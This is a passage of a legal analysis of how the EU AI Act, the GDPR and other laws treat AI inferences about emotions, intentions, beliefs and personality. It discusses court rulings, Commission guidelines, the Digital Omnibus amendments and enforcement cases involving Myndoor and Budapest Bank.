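The high-risk list and the duty to inform people both use the defined term "emotion recognition system", which covers only systems that use biometric data. The workplace ban does not use that term, so it may be broader. Horiuchi points out that it refers to systems that infer emotions and does not repeat the condition about biometric data. Read literally, it would stop an employer from using a language model to look for frustration in employees' emails.

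The European Commission rejects the literal reading. It limits the ban to biometric data, which excludes the analysis of text, to keep the ban consistent with the Act's other rules on emotion recognition. Its example is a system that judges the style or tone of an article, which few people would want to ban. But it also says more generally that inferring emotions without biometric data is outside the ban, and that would include the emails.

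There are good arguments for and against applying the ban to text analysis. In favour, lawmakers had a defined term available and chose other words, and an employee is no freer to refuse when her employer analyses her emails than when it analyses her face. Against, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 44*, which explains the ban, describes the danger in terms of systems that infer emotions or intentions from biometric data. A literal reading might also ban a tool that warns staff when a draft reply sounds rude. The recital makes the Commission's interpretation more likely to survive in court, but it is a weak reason to leave employees without protection.

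That interpretation leaves companies an easy way around the ban. A call centre barred from analysing its employees' tone of voice could transcribe their calls and analyse the words instead. The earlier comparison of 19 models suggests that it might lose no accuracy, since the models named emotions correctly more often from text than from audio. National governments could close this gap for workers, because the Act lets them adopt laws that protect employees better.

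### Intentions

The workplace ban mentions emotions but not intentions. The European Commission reads it as covering both, again relying on the definition in Article 3(39). Software that claims to detect from an employee's face that she intends to resign would therefore be banned under the Commission's reading, but only high-risk under a literal one.

If a court followed the literal text, employers could not look for emotions in emails, but they could look for intentions in faces, subject to the high-risk requirements. Under the Commission's reading, they could look for emotions in emails but not for intentions in faces. Neither reading stops an employer from using a language model to estimate from an employee's messages whether she plans to leave, which is probably the cheaper service to sell.

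### Political and religious beliefs

Article 5(1)(g) bans systems that sort individuals by their biometric data to deduce their political opinions, trade union membership, or religious or philosophical beliefs. It also covers deductions about race, sex life and sexual orientation. Unlike the ban on inferring emotions, it applies in every setting, so shops and political parties must obey it, as must employers.

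In an example from the European Commission, the Act forbids a social media platform from analysing the faces in its users' photos to guess their politics and then sending them targeted political messages. But the Commission says the ban does not cover sorting people by their social media activity, so the platform could still guess the same users' politics from their captions and comments, which language models already do fairly well.

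An exception allows labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric datasets, for example to sort images by hair colour during a police investigation. Developers can also label a dataset by ethnicity to check that it represents every group.

The list of beliefs has no catch-all for other beliefs. If a shop's cameras sorted customers by whether they thought its prices were fair, that belief would not be on the list. The shop would only have to tell customers about the system, unless the system also inferred an emotion.

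### Bans that do not depend on biometric data

Four other bans apply whatever data a system uses, so they can reach inference from text.

Article 5(1)(d) bans systems that predict whether someone will commit a crime "based solely on" profiling or an assessment of personality. Lawmakers wanted authorities to judge people on what they have done. The European Commission gives the example of a police force that predicts terrorism from age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status. Another police system scores children partly by the supposed risk levels of their siblings and friends. A force would also break the rule if it predicted crime using only a personality score from someone's old posts.

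Because the ban includes the word "solely", police could try to avoid it by adding one more factor to the calculation. The Commission says any extra factor must be "real, substantial and meaningful". The ban also does not apply when a system supports a human assessment that already rests on objective facts linked to a crime. Police therefore cannot start from a person's supposed character, but they can consider it once they have evidence against her, in which case the system is high-risk.

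The law is less clear about supermarket cameras that flag a customer as about to commit a robbery. The Commission says the ban on inferring emotions does not cover them if the shop has sufficient safeguards and does not track its staff. The ban on crime prediction can apply to private companies in some cases, but a shop would have a much stronger defence if its system reacted to a customer's behaviour rather than to the sort of person she appeared to be.

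Article 5(1)(c) bans social scoring, which includes classifying people by their social behaviour or personality. It applies if the score leads to bad treatment based on data from an unrelated part of someone's life, or to treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate. This may be the most useful ban for the job applicant whom a screening service scores as emotionally unstable from her old posts, because she wrote them in her private life and the employer used them to deny her work. The employer would reply that assessing candidates is a legitimate purpose, and the Act's recitals do allow lawful evaluation for a specific purpose. She could answer that a legitimate purpose does not make the treatment proportionate, especially if such scores correlate only weakly with personality.

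The bans on manipulation, in Article 5(1)(a) and (b), concern what a company does with an inference. The first covers subliminal techniques and "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The second covers exploiting people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or a specific social or economic situation. Both apply only if the system's objective or effect is to distort someone's behaviour, and if it causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to do so.

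These conditions leave much of the profitable use of weak inferences outside the ban. For example, an advertiser might buy a list of people with high neuroticism scores and sell them home alarms they do not need. A personality trait is not a listed vulnerability, and a modest purchase is probably not significant harm. A chatbot that detected severe depression and pushed the user towards gambling would be a much clearer breach, because severe depression can be a disability and the losses could be ruinous.

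### Where each inference falls

The table below shows how the Act classifies systems according to what they infer and the data they infer it from. Some of these classifications depend on the Commission's guidelines, which a court could reject.

| What the system infers | From biometric data | From other data, such as the meaning of a text |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion, at work or in education | Banned, except for medical or safety reasons | High-risk for uses such as hiring, otherwise not specifically covered (Commission's reading) |
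| Emotion, elsewhere | High-risk | Not specifically covered |
| Intention, at work or in education | Banned (Commission's reading) or high-risk (literal reading) | High-risk for uses such as hiring, otherwise not specifically covered |
| Intention, elsewhere | High-risk | Not specifically covered |
| Political, religious or philosophical belief | Banned | Not specifically covered |
| Other belief | Notice only | Not specifically covered |

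A system's purpose can move it to a stricter category. Predicting a crime from profiling alone is banned in either column, as are manipulation and social scoring that meet the conditions above. The high-risk list also includes tools for hiring and managing workers, some systems that decide access to education, and credit scoring. These entries apply whether a language model analyzes an applicant's letters or a camera monitors her.

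The Act therefore still treats the applicant's two possible scores differently. The score from her old posts makes the screening service high-risk because the employer uses it for hiring. The score from a headset uses biometric data, so the Act may ban it. The service could argue that emotional instability is a lasting trait rather than an emotion, but this would be hard to defend if the headset measured how strongly she reacted to things.

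### What high-risk status and notice require

A high-risk system is legal if its provider and deployer meet the requirements. The provider must manage the system's risks, use suitable data, document how it works and make it accurate enough for its purpose. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the competence and authority to overrule the system.

The accuracy requirement is harder to apply to emotions than to most other things. El-Tawil and colleagues found that, for speech, a model can match observers' labels far better than it matches the speakers' own ratings. A provider free to choose its own ground truth would naturally choose the observers' labels. Even a strict accuracy test would not protect someone whose secret the system had inferred correctly.

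The European Commission gives several examples of emotion recognition that is high-risk but not banned:

- police body cameras that flag an "aggressive posture"
- cameras that screen a concert audience for anger
- call-centre software that judges whether customers are satisfied
- a smartwatch that tells its wearer what mood she is in.

The watch is high-risk even if only the wearer sees the result. That seems strict compared with the treatment of AI companions, the chatbots that people use as friends or partners. A text-only companion is not specifically high-risk, however much it infers about a user's feelings from what she writes. It might become high-risk if it analysed her voice or face during a call.

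Article 50(3) also requires deployers to inform people who are exposed to emotion recognition or to any sorting by biometric data. The European Commission (2026) published guidelines on this duty on 20 July. Deployers must tell people clearly, at the latest when the system is first used on them, even if the system analyses recordings later. For example, a game could show a message before it starts to record a player's emotions, and a museum could put a sign at the entrance to a room.

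The notice can be very short, because the AI Act requires the deployer to disclose that the system is operating but not to explain why. A shopper who reads a sign about mood detection can leave, but she cannot use Article 50(3) to find out what the shop concluded about her. Giving notice does not make an unlawful system lawful, and data protection law may require the deployer to do more.

### The police ban that Parliament gave up

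In its June 2023 negotiating position, the European Parliament wanted a wider ban on inferring emotions, covering law enforcement and border control as well as workplaces and education. Member states' governments had not proposed this, and the agreement the two sides reached that December kept the ban only for workplaces and education. The Act classifies the use of lie detectors and similar tools by police and migration authorities as high-risk.

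The case for the wider ban is strong because both reasons for the workplace ban also apply to police use. The science behind emotion recognition is no better in police interviews than in workplaces. Suspects and asylum seekers have even less freedom to refuse than employees, and a mistake can harm them more than losing a job would. The civil society groups whose statement Amnesty International published in 2021 had asked for a general ban on emotion recognition.

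Supporters of police use can reply that officers sometimes need to act before anyone gets hurt, and that human oversight reduces the danger of a wrong inference. This argument is somewhat persuasive for a camera that helps officers notice a fight about to start, but much less so for a lie detector, because the person being questioned poses no immediate threat and the officer has few independent ways to check the result.

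Police also have an exemption from the duty to inform people. The European Commission explains that other exemptions in Article 50 require a law that expressly authorises secret use. For emotion recognition, the general rules on police powers need only permit such use, with appropriate safeguards. This makes the exemption easiest to obtain for emotion recognition, even though the Act itself questions the technology's scientific basis.

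### The timetable after the 2026 amendment

The bans on inferring emotions and beliefs have applied since 2 February 2025. The duty to inform people has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*. The high-risk requirements were due to start on the same day, but lawmakers postponed them in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI.

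Stand-alone systems now have until 2 December 2027 to comply. This group covers nearly all the high-risk systems discussed here, including emotion recognition and hiring software. Systems built into products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, have until 2 August 2028.

Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. A company that follows the official standards can presume that it complies with the Act. Without those standards, companies would have had to work out for themselves how accurate their systems needed to be. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the others were still in development.

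Lawmakers had meant the two duties to start together, but the postponement separates them. A shop that reads its customers' moods must put up a notice, but the Act does not require its system to be tested or accurate until December 2027. A police force with the necessary legal powers does not even have to put up a notice. The employer that buys the applicant's text-based score has no high-risk duties yet. Data protection law still applies to all three.

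Existing systems may have even longer to comply because the Act gives them a grace period, which the amendment clarifies, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The Commission's guidelines on high-risk systems were still a draft when it consulted on them in mid-2026, so examples such as the smartwatch could change. The Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded.

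### South Korea's tiers without bans

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, also sorts AI by risk but has no list of banned practices. The version the National Assembly passed in December 2024 names fields in which AI counts as "high-impact". These include hiring, lending and other decisions that seriously affect people's rights, the assessment of school pupils, and the analysis of biometric information in criminal investigations. Companies in these fields must manage risks, provide human oversight and, where technically possible, explain their AI systems' results.

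The Korean law has no separate category for emotion recognition. A company that monitored its customers' moods by camera would not face special duties just for inferring emotions, and the law would not forbid an employer to analyse its staff's voices for anger. But the hiring category depends on the decision being made, not on the data used, so the job applicant would get the same protection whether her score came from a headset or from her old posts.

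## Does general data protection law already cover inferred mental states?

General data protection law already mostly covers inferred mental states. The GDPR, which has applied since 2018, covers any information about an identifiable person, including a score for emotional instability, whether a company inferred it from a headset, a voice or old posts. Its strictest rules protect inferences about someone's depression, religion or politics, but usually not about their boredom, hostility or suggestibility. California also treats an inference as personal information if a business uses it to build a profile.

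The GDPR gives people rights and also makes companies manage risk. If a company scores a job applicant, she can ask for the score and may be able to object to it, and the company needs a lawful basis for producing it. If the company plans extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to significant decisions, it must first assess the risks to their rights. The AI Act leaves these duties in place. An employer who uses a language model to look for anger in staff emails must still comply with the GDPR, even though the Commission thinks the AI Act's ban on inferring emotions at work does not apply.

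### When an inference is personal data

In 2017, the EU Court of Justice held that personal data include opinions and assessments, as long as they relate to a person through their content, purpose or effect (C-434/16). Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant, had brought the case because he wanted to see his failed exam paper, and the court found that the examiner's comments on his answers were personal data. The applicant's score meets all three criteria because it describes her, the employer uses it to judge her, and it leads to her rejection.

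A statistical guess about a person's opinions can also count as personal data. Austria's postal company used social and demographic data to estimate which political parties people were likely to favour, and one man sued after learning that it had assigned him a high affinity with a party. Austria's Supreme Court treated the estimate as personal data about his political opinions.

Companies have a better argument for withholding their reasoning. In 2014 the Court of Justice held that the facts about the applicant in a Dutch immigration file were personal data, but that the legal analysis was not itself personal data (C-141/12 and C-372/12). A screening service could cite that ruling to withhold its working notes, but it would struggle to withhold the score.

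The GDPR does not cover figures about groups. If a shop learns only that a third of its customers looked bored, that figure is not personal data, though the shop probably processed personal data if it filmed customers' faces to calculate it.

### When an inference reveals something sensitive

Article 9 bans companies from processing special category data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. These categories include data about health, sex life, and sexual orientation, and data "revealing" political opinions or religious or philosophical beliefs. In C-184/20 (2022), the Court of Justice had to decide whether data can reveal such things indirectly.

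Lithuanian law required the head of a publicly funded body to declare his private interests, and an ethics commission published such declarations online. The declarations named the person's spouse or partner, so a reader could deduce the person's sexual orientation. The court held that publishing the name therefore counted as processing special category data. Otherwise, companies and governments could avoid Article 9 by collecting or publishing information that reveals a sensitive fact only indirectly.

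Two later rulings suggest that it makes little difference that a language model's guess about someone's politics is often wrong, whereas a partner's name is strong evidence. In a 2023 case between Meta and Germany's competition authority (C-252/21), the court held that Article 9 applies whether or not the revealed information is correct, and whether or not the company wanted it. In 2024 it held that an order for medicine from an online pharmacy was health data even if the customer might have been buying for someone else (C-21/23). A company that labels a user as a probable conservative is therefore very likely to be processing data about the user's political opinions.

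The rulings are hard to limit because, as Solove argues, almost any data might reveal something sensitive. If applied fully, the court's approach would require an Article 9 exception for much of ordinary commerce. But it focuses on what a company can learn about a person, which is the right focus for inference, and a company that deliberately produces a depression score has little basis for claiming that the rulings cover it only incidentally.

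The service that scored the applicant from her old posts might rely on another exception, for data that a person has "manifestly made public". However, she published no diagnosis in those posts. The court took a strict view of this exception in 2024, when the privacy campaigner Max Schrems challenged Meta (C-446/21). Schrems had mentioned his sexual orientation at a public event, but the court held that this did not entitle Meta to use other data about it to target him with advertising. An employer would also struggle to rely on consent, because an applicant who wants the job is seldom free to refuse.

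### Boredom, hostility and suggestibility

Article 9 lists kinds of information that lawmakers associated with discrimination and persecution. Emotions, intentions and personality traits are not among them. A finding that an employee is bored, that a tenant is hostile or that a shopper is easy to persuade is not special category data unless it also reveals something on the list.

The score for emotional instability is a borderline case. Health data include information about a person's mental health, so the applicant has a strong argument if the service presents instability as a sign of likely burnout or depression. The service would reply that it measures an ordinary personality trait. The court's broad approach favours her, but none of these rulings settles the point.

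Brain data are not on the GDPR's list of special categories either. Kiesow Cortez (2025), in *Neurotechnology and Privacy*, argues that the GDPR covers neural data better than the law does in many other regions, because it defines sensitive data broadly and has strong enforcement tools. Even so, an EEG recording that reveals epilepsy is special category data, while one that a game uses only to detect boredom probably is not. At a 2025 panel reported in Digital Watch's *Neurotechnology and privacy* (2025), the legal researcher Petra Zandonella said that lawmakers could feasibly add neural data to Article 9, as they had done with biometric data. That change would protect an EEG recording used to detect boredom, but not mouse movements used to infer boredom.

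UNESCO's 2025 recommendation on neurotechnology is broader. According to Horiuchi, it asks governments to consider treating both neural and non-neural data as sensitive if they allow inferences about mental states. The recommendation is not binding, and applying it literally would raise the same difficulty as the court's rulings.

Data protection law still places some limits on inferences outside Article 9. A company must use data fairly, for a stated purpose and with a legal basis. Without consent, that basis would often be the company's "legitimate interests", which must not be outweighed by the interests of the people concerned. In the 2023 Meta case, the court held that Facebook's interest in funding itself through personalised advertising did not outweigh the rights of users who had not consented. An advertiser that scored people for suggestibility would have an even weaker case, while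 an employer checking whether safety training bores its staff would have a stronger one. Under the balancing test, both could decide to go ahead before having to argue their case.

### Seeing and disputing an opinion

Under Article 15, the applicant can ask for a copy of her personal data, which includes what a company has inferred about her, according to guidance from the EU's data protection authorities. A company that obtains data about her from elsewhere must normally inform her within a month, so she should not have to guess that a score exists. The separate right to transfer data to another service does not cover the score, because it applies only to data she provided.

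Correcting the score is harder. Article 16 lets people correct inaccurate data, but an opinion can be accurately recorded and still be unfair. In Nowak's case, the court said data might be inaccurate if somebody had mixed up the exam papers, or if the comments did not properly record the examiner's view. It did not let candidates use data protection law to get a better mark. By analogy, the applicant could correct a score based on another woman's posts. If the posts were hers and she thought the model was wrong, she might only be able to add a statement to her file.

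The service can make its score even harder to correct by expressing it as a probability. A claim that she has a 60% chance of being less stable than average may be statistically sound even if she is perfectly stable.

She can exercise her right to object under Article 21 without showing an error. If the company relies on legitimate interests, she can object on grounds relating to her situation, and it must stop unless it has compelling reasons to continue. The right is absolute for direct marketing, so an advertiser must stop profiling her for that purpose when she asks. Objecting is the better remedy for an inference that is correct but intrusive. In hiring, it often comes too late because the employer may have rejected her before she learns of the score.

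### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects. The GDPR's introductory recitals give online recruitment without human involvement as an example. A company may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorises them or if the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on contract or consent, the person can demand human review and contest the result. The conditions are stricter if the decision uses special category data.

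Because of the word "solely", a screening service could argue that it only supplied a score and the employer made the decision. The Court of Justice rejected this argument in December 2023 (C-634/21), in a case where a lender had refused someone a loan and SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had supplied the score. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise there would be a gap in protection, because the lender usually could not explain the score and the agency, which could, would escape Article 22.

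The same reasoning should apply to a manager who signs off on rejections without reading them. If a low score nearly always leads to rejection, the screening service has made the decision. Article 22 probably does not apply if the employer also interviews applicants and often overrules the score. It also does not cover most targeted advertising, because seeing an advertisement rarely has a significant enough effect on a person.

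An applicant covered by Article 22 can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". In Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of a credit agency's automated assessment. The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result. A complex formula would not be enough, but showing how far different personal data would have changed the result might help. If the agency claimed that an explanation would expose trade secrets, it had to give the disputed information to a court or regulator, which would weigh both sides' interests.

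An explanation might be that the applicant's score would have passed without six posts about insomnia. That would help her show that the service had inferred a health problem, but it would not show whether such posts are good evidence of instability or whether an employer should be looking for instability at all.

### A right to reasonable inferences

Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt proposed a way to address those questions in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019). They argued that European data protection law gives people much less control over inferences than over the data they provide, because the Court of Justice had left judging the quality of an assessment mostly to other areas of law.

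The proposed right to reasonable inferences would apply to "high-risk" inferences, meaning those that invade privacy, damage someone's reputation, or are hard to verify but used in important decisions. Before drawing one, a company would have to explain why the data are an acceptable basis for it, why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the purpose, and whether the data and method are accurate and statistically reliable. People could then challenge an inference as unreasonable.

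The screening service would have to justify using information about an applicant's private life, show that emotional stability matters for the job, and publish evidence about its model. These requirements would improve on Article 16 because the applicant could challenge the method without proving what her personality is like. They would also cover accurate inferences, since a reliable depression score could still be unreasonable if an employer had no good reason to want it.

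One objection is that "acceptable" is vague, so companies and judges might disagree about it for years. Proving reliability also raises the ground-truth problem again, since a company could test its system only against observers' labels. If regulators insisted on self-reports instead, companies would have to collect more intimate data. Wachter and Mittelstadt themselves discuss how intellectual property and trade secrets could obstruct disclosure.

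A lawyer could also argue that the right is unnecessary because the GDPR already requires fairness, accuracy and risk assessments. The SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet rulings, both issued after the article, strengthen that argument for automated decisions. They do little to support it when a manager merely considers a hostility score, or when a company stores one but has not yet used it. The most serious objection is that the right is vague, but lawmakers could make it less so by naming unacceptable purposes in particular settings, such as screening applicants for signs of depression.

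### California's rule on profiles

California's neural data clause excludes inferences from nonneural information, but the state's general privacy law treats many of them as personal information when a business uses them to profile someone's characteristics. Suggestibility is clearly such a characteristic, though boredom might be too brief to count as one.

In a 2022 opinion, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, concluded that consumers can ask to see inferences that a business generated internally, even if the business drew them from public records or other material that the law exempts. This would help the applicant whose posts were public. The business does not have to reveal its algorithm. The right covers only inferences made to create a profile of the consumer, so it does not cover a full postcode that a company works out only to deliver a parcel. Courts give such opinions weight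 but do not have to follow them.

Her right to delete the profile is less secure, because the statute refers to information that a business collected "from the consumer". A company could argue that it created the score itself. California also has no equivalent of the GDPR's requirement for a legal basis.

From 1 January 2027, state regulations also require businesses to notify applicants in advance if software will replace, or substantially replace, human judgement in hiring, and to explain the software's output on request. Applicants can opt out unless the employer uses the software only to assess their ability to do the job, and it works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate.

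### Proposed changes to the GDPR

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR through the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. According to Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus proposals to reform data and AI laws*, a leaked draft would have limited special category data to data that directly reveal a sensitive characteristic. This would have excluded data from which a company could infer the characteristic, undoing the ruling in C-184/20. The Commission removed the change before publishing its proposal. Anu Talus, who chaired the board of EU data protection authorities, said she was "quite relieved" (Newman, 2025, *EDPB chair relieved changes to sensitive data scope dropped from GDPR amendments*).

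The Council of member states' governments agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, and that the European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February. The existing GDPR therefore still applied in December 2026. Members of Parliament had tabled more than 1,000 amendments on data protection and online privacy, according to *Ranking*, an analysis by the privacy group noyb, so the text could still change a great deal.

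Neither the published proposal nor the Council's position removes inferred data from the special categories. The Council would add an exception for AI development and operation, but KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) reports that it covers only sensitive data left in training material by accident. A company that finds such data would have to delete them or, if that is technically impossible, keep them out of the system's outputs and away from third parties. The Council's June draft, *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), also ruled out the exception where a company needs the sensitive data for its purpose, or where users give them to a system in use. On those terms, neither a service designed to detect depression nor a chatbot whose users describe their symptoms could use the exception.

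The Council would keep the GDPR's definition of personal data, as White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. But it would clarify that pseudonymised data, meaning data stripped of direct identifiers such as names, are not personal data for a recipient who cannot identify the people concerned. A research company in that position could then study mood in pseudonymised messages outside the GDPR. According to KIberblick, companies that process data for someone else would remain covered, so the screening service could not avoid the GDPR this way if it worked on the employer's behalf.

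The larger risk is to the rights people use to discover and challenge inferences. The Commission wanted to let companies refuse access requests from people who abuse their rights for purposes other than protecting their data. The applicant might want her score to sue for discrimination, and a company could call that another purpose. The data protection authorities replied that abuse should depend on abusive intent, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. The Council's June draft moved in that direction, giving examples of abuse such as offering to withdraw a request in return for a benefit. The final wording matters to workers because Uber drivers have used access requests to defend their employment rights, according to netzpolitik.org's page *Digitaler Omnibus*.

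The June draft would also have made Article 22's contract exception easier to use by letting a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. An employer with thousands of applicants could then more easily justify rejecting them automatically, although applicants could still demand human review under the current safeguards. It is unconfirmed whether the October text kept this change.

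## How have European regulators treated emotion inference so far?

European regulators have decided very few cases about emotion inference. The two confirmed decisions were both made under the GDPR. In 2022 Hungary's data protection authority fined a bank for analysing customers' emotions on the phone, and in May 2026 Italy's authority warned a start-up whose software estimates workers' stress from their chat messages. There is no confirmed decision enforcing the AI Act's ban on inferring emotions at work, although the ban has applied since February 2025.

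### Myndoor and the weekly stress report

Myndoor, an Italian start-up, sells a plug-in for the workplace chat services Slack and Microsoft Teams. Employers buy it, but each worker decides whether to switch it on. If she does, an AI model analyses the messages she sends, estimates her stress level and offers suggestions.

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, opened an investigation after press reports that many public bodies used the plug-in. According to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 14 maggio 2026* (2026), decision no. 342, inspectors questioned the company in June 2025 and learned that the main public body in those reports had not bought the product. The Garante therefore examined what employers in general could do with it.

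An employer could not see a worker's messages or individual score, but it could ask for a weekly report on stress among the staff who used the plug-in, if there were at least ten of them. For Teams, the report covered the whole workforce instead of single departments, which made individuals harder to identify. Only one company had received these reports. When its number of users fell, the system stopped producing new reports and blocked access to the old ones.

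The Garante found no violation. It accepted that Myndoor, not the employer, was responsible for the workers' data, and it compared the plug-in to health insurance or counselling that an employer pays for without learning how staff use it. The company that received the reports had no additional information it could use to identify anyone. The GDPR applies only when somebody actually processes personal data, and there was no proof that any employer had done so.

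The Garante issued a warning to Myndoor under Article 58(2)(a) of the GDPR, which lets an authority tell a company that planned processing is likely to break the law. It could not rule out that a future employer would work out which workers were behind the figures, which it stressed would depend on the size of the organisation and the make-up of its staff. It told Myndoor to prevent employers from learning what the system had inferred, even indirectly through the report.

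A minimum of ten users may not be enough to stop a manager from estimating one person's score. Suppose a report gives the average stress score of eleven users as 50 out of 100. One woman then goes on leave, and the average for the other ten falls to 46. If their scores have not changed, hers was 90. Real scores would vary from week to week, so the manager's estimate would be rough, but it might still affect how he treated her.

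The Garante did not set a safe minimum number of users. Myndoor would have a good argument that the average was anonymous and outside the GDPR if thousands of people used the plug-in at one employer, but almost no argument for a firm with 15 employees. The Garante also did not order Myndoor to withdraw the report, though it said the company should assess whether to disable functions that probably conflict with the law.

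The Garante was less strict about whether workers had a free choice. It treated their use of the plug-in as voluntary and did not discuss whether an employer that had paid for it might pressure staff to switch it on.

### The law behind the warning

The rule that employers may not know how stressed their workers are came from Italian labour law. Article 113 of Italy's Privacy Code refers to the Workers' Statute of 1970, which forbids employers to collect information that is not relevant to the job. Breaking this ban can be a crime. The Garante held that the ban covers information about workers' emotions, including their well-being and stress. The GDPR lets countries adopt specific protections for employees and requires employers to respect those protections when handling personal data. It also gave the Garante the power to issue the warning.

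Myndoor stated in its privacy notice that the analysis was for preventive medicine, diagnosis and care. That purpose could not justify giving employers the results, because the Workers' Statute also forbids employers to carry out their own health checks on staff, which Italian safety law leaves to a company doctor. According to a law firm's summary on Mondaq, employers are therefore not allowed to see the information even when they want it to prevent illness.

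The Garante also cited the AI Act's ban, which in its view confirms that employers must not receive what an AI system has inferred about their staff. But it did not find that the plug-in breached the ban, and the formal warning lists only articles of the GDPR and the Privacy Code. In the legal digest *Diritto e nuove tecnologie* (Orlando and Zampone, 2026), Riccardo Maraga and Maria Chiara Garofalo also read the reference to the ban as reinforcing the Garante's reasoning. They note that the plug-in analyses text and not biometric data, which is also why the European Commission's guidelines would leave it outside the ban.

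*Italy warns AI startup Slack stress detection plug-in may violate two EU laws* (2026), from the trade site PPC Land, describes the warning as one of the first European enforcement actions to invoke both the GDPR and the AI Act. That is accurate if "invoke" means "mention", but the headline's claim that the plug-in may violate both laws goes further than the warning does.

The Garante's approval of the basic product is further evidence that the ban did not decide the case. The ban applies to selling or using a system that infers emotions at work, whoever sees the result. If the ban covered text, Myndoor would need the medical or safety exception even for a score that only the worker could see. The Garante welcomed keeping the score private to the worker and objected only to the risk that employers would learn the results. The labour rule addresses this risk, so the Garante would very probably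 have issued the same warning without the AI Act.

Because the Italian rule concerns what an employer finds out, it should apply to stress inferred from a headset, a voice or a chat message. It also applies whether the inference is right or wrong. The Garante said expressly that it was not assessing whether Myndoor's scores were scientifically reliable, although it warned in general terms that opaque models can produce biased results and unforeseen inferences. The rule's main weakness is that it binds only employers, so it would not stop a bank from analysing its customers.

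### Budapest Bank's angry callers

The Hungarian authority dealt with Budapest Bank, which did analyse its customers. The authority's own summary of the case appears in the European Data Protection Board's *Data protection issues arising in connection with the use of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), on the board's website. The bank recorded every customer service call. Each night, software searched the new recordings for keywords and estimated the callers' emotional state. It then ranked customers by how likely they were to be dissatisfied or angry, and employees used the list to decide whom to call back. The bank stored the results with the recordings for 45 days.

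The authority learned of the analysis during another procedure and began investigating in 2021. The investigation covered May 2018 to September 2021, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin in *Budapest Bank stung with fine for carrying out emotional AI analysis incorrectly* (2022). The bank had not told customers about the emotion analysis or given them a technical means of objecting to it, and it had known of both failings when it planned the system. Its impact assessment recognised a high risk to customers' rights, but the bank did not put its safeguards into practice.

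On 8 February 2022 the authority ordered the bank to stop processing customers' emotional states, and allowed it to continue the rest of the analysis only if it complied with the GDPR. It also fined the bank 250 million forints, according to the law firm CMS in *Hungary data authority issues heavy fine for the use of AI voice recording analysis*. The authority put this at about €650,000, and law firms' conversions go up to €700,000. Chambers' *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* (2025) reports that a court later upheld the decision.

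The bank's breaches included failing to establish a lawful basis, inform customers, let them object, and build data protection into the system. The authority did not list a breach of Article 9, which covers special category data, so it could penalise the bank without showing that a customer's anger was as sensitive in law as her health or religion. None of the listed breaches depends on voice recordings either, so a bank that secretly ranked customers by the anger in their emails could face the same objections.

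The decision gives less protection against a company that follows the procedures, such as a bank that tells callers about the analysis, lets them opt out, and weighs its interests against theirs with real safeguards in place. The Hungarian authority doubted that this would be easy, because AI is hard to use transparently and its results may be biased and difficult to check. But it did not rule out companies analysing customers' emotions, and the AI Act does not forbid it either.

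The bank's employees may have had a stronger claim under current law. CMS reports that the bank also used the results to rate the quality of work. The AI Act's ban would apply if the software had inferred the employees' own emotions, but it less clearly covers using a customer's anger to judge the employee who took her call.

### Warnings in other countries

The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, has studied emotion recognition closely, but no Dutch penalty for it is confirmed. In October 2024 the authority asked for comments on the ban on emotion recognition in workplaces and education (DataGuidance, *Netherlands*). Respondents complained that the definitions were unclear (Werner, 2025, *Dutch Regulators Call for Clarity on AI Emotion Recognition Ban in Workplaces and Schools*). In April 2025 it opened another consultation, on emotion recognition outside those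 settings (Digital Policy Alert, *Data Protection Authority opened consultation on societal use of emotion Artificial Intelligence*).

That July the Dutch privacy regulator called the technology "dubious and risky", in the words of MLex's *Using AI for emotion recognition is ‘risky,’ Dutch privacy regulator warns* (2025). It had looked at customer service, wearables and language models, and found that companies' methods were not always clear, that the results might be unreliable and that people did not always know a system was analysing them. Security Management's *AP waarschuwt voor inzetten AI bij herkennen van emoties* quotes the regulator's chair, Aleid Wolfsen, as saying that a fast heartbeat does not always mean fear, nor a loud voice anger.

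Wolfsen also said that society should decide democratically whether it wants these systems at all, which is a broader question than whether a particular company has complied with the GDPR.

The Dutch authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, next raised concerns about AI in recruitment, which is closer to the case of the job applicant with the emotional instability score. Its February report, *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland* (2026), found that employers were using games to filter applicants and that outsiders could not tell how some online tests predicted whether a person suited a job. In one test, the employer received more detailed results than the candidate did. The authority considered this hard to reconcile with the candidate's right to an explanation, because she could hardly defend herself against findings she had not seen. In 2026 it planned to learn more about which systems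 recruiters use and to make applicants aware of their rights.

Regulators in Germany and Spain have also issued guidance. The German network regulator's page *Prohibited practices* (Bundesnetzagentur), like the Commission's guidelines, lists a system that monitors students' or teachers' attention as an example of what the AI Act bans. In summer 2026 the Spanish data protection authority announced in its newsletter, *Boletín Informativo Nº47* (AEPD, 2026), a document on neural data outside health care, which covers technology that can reveal, infer or influence mental states.

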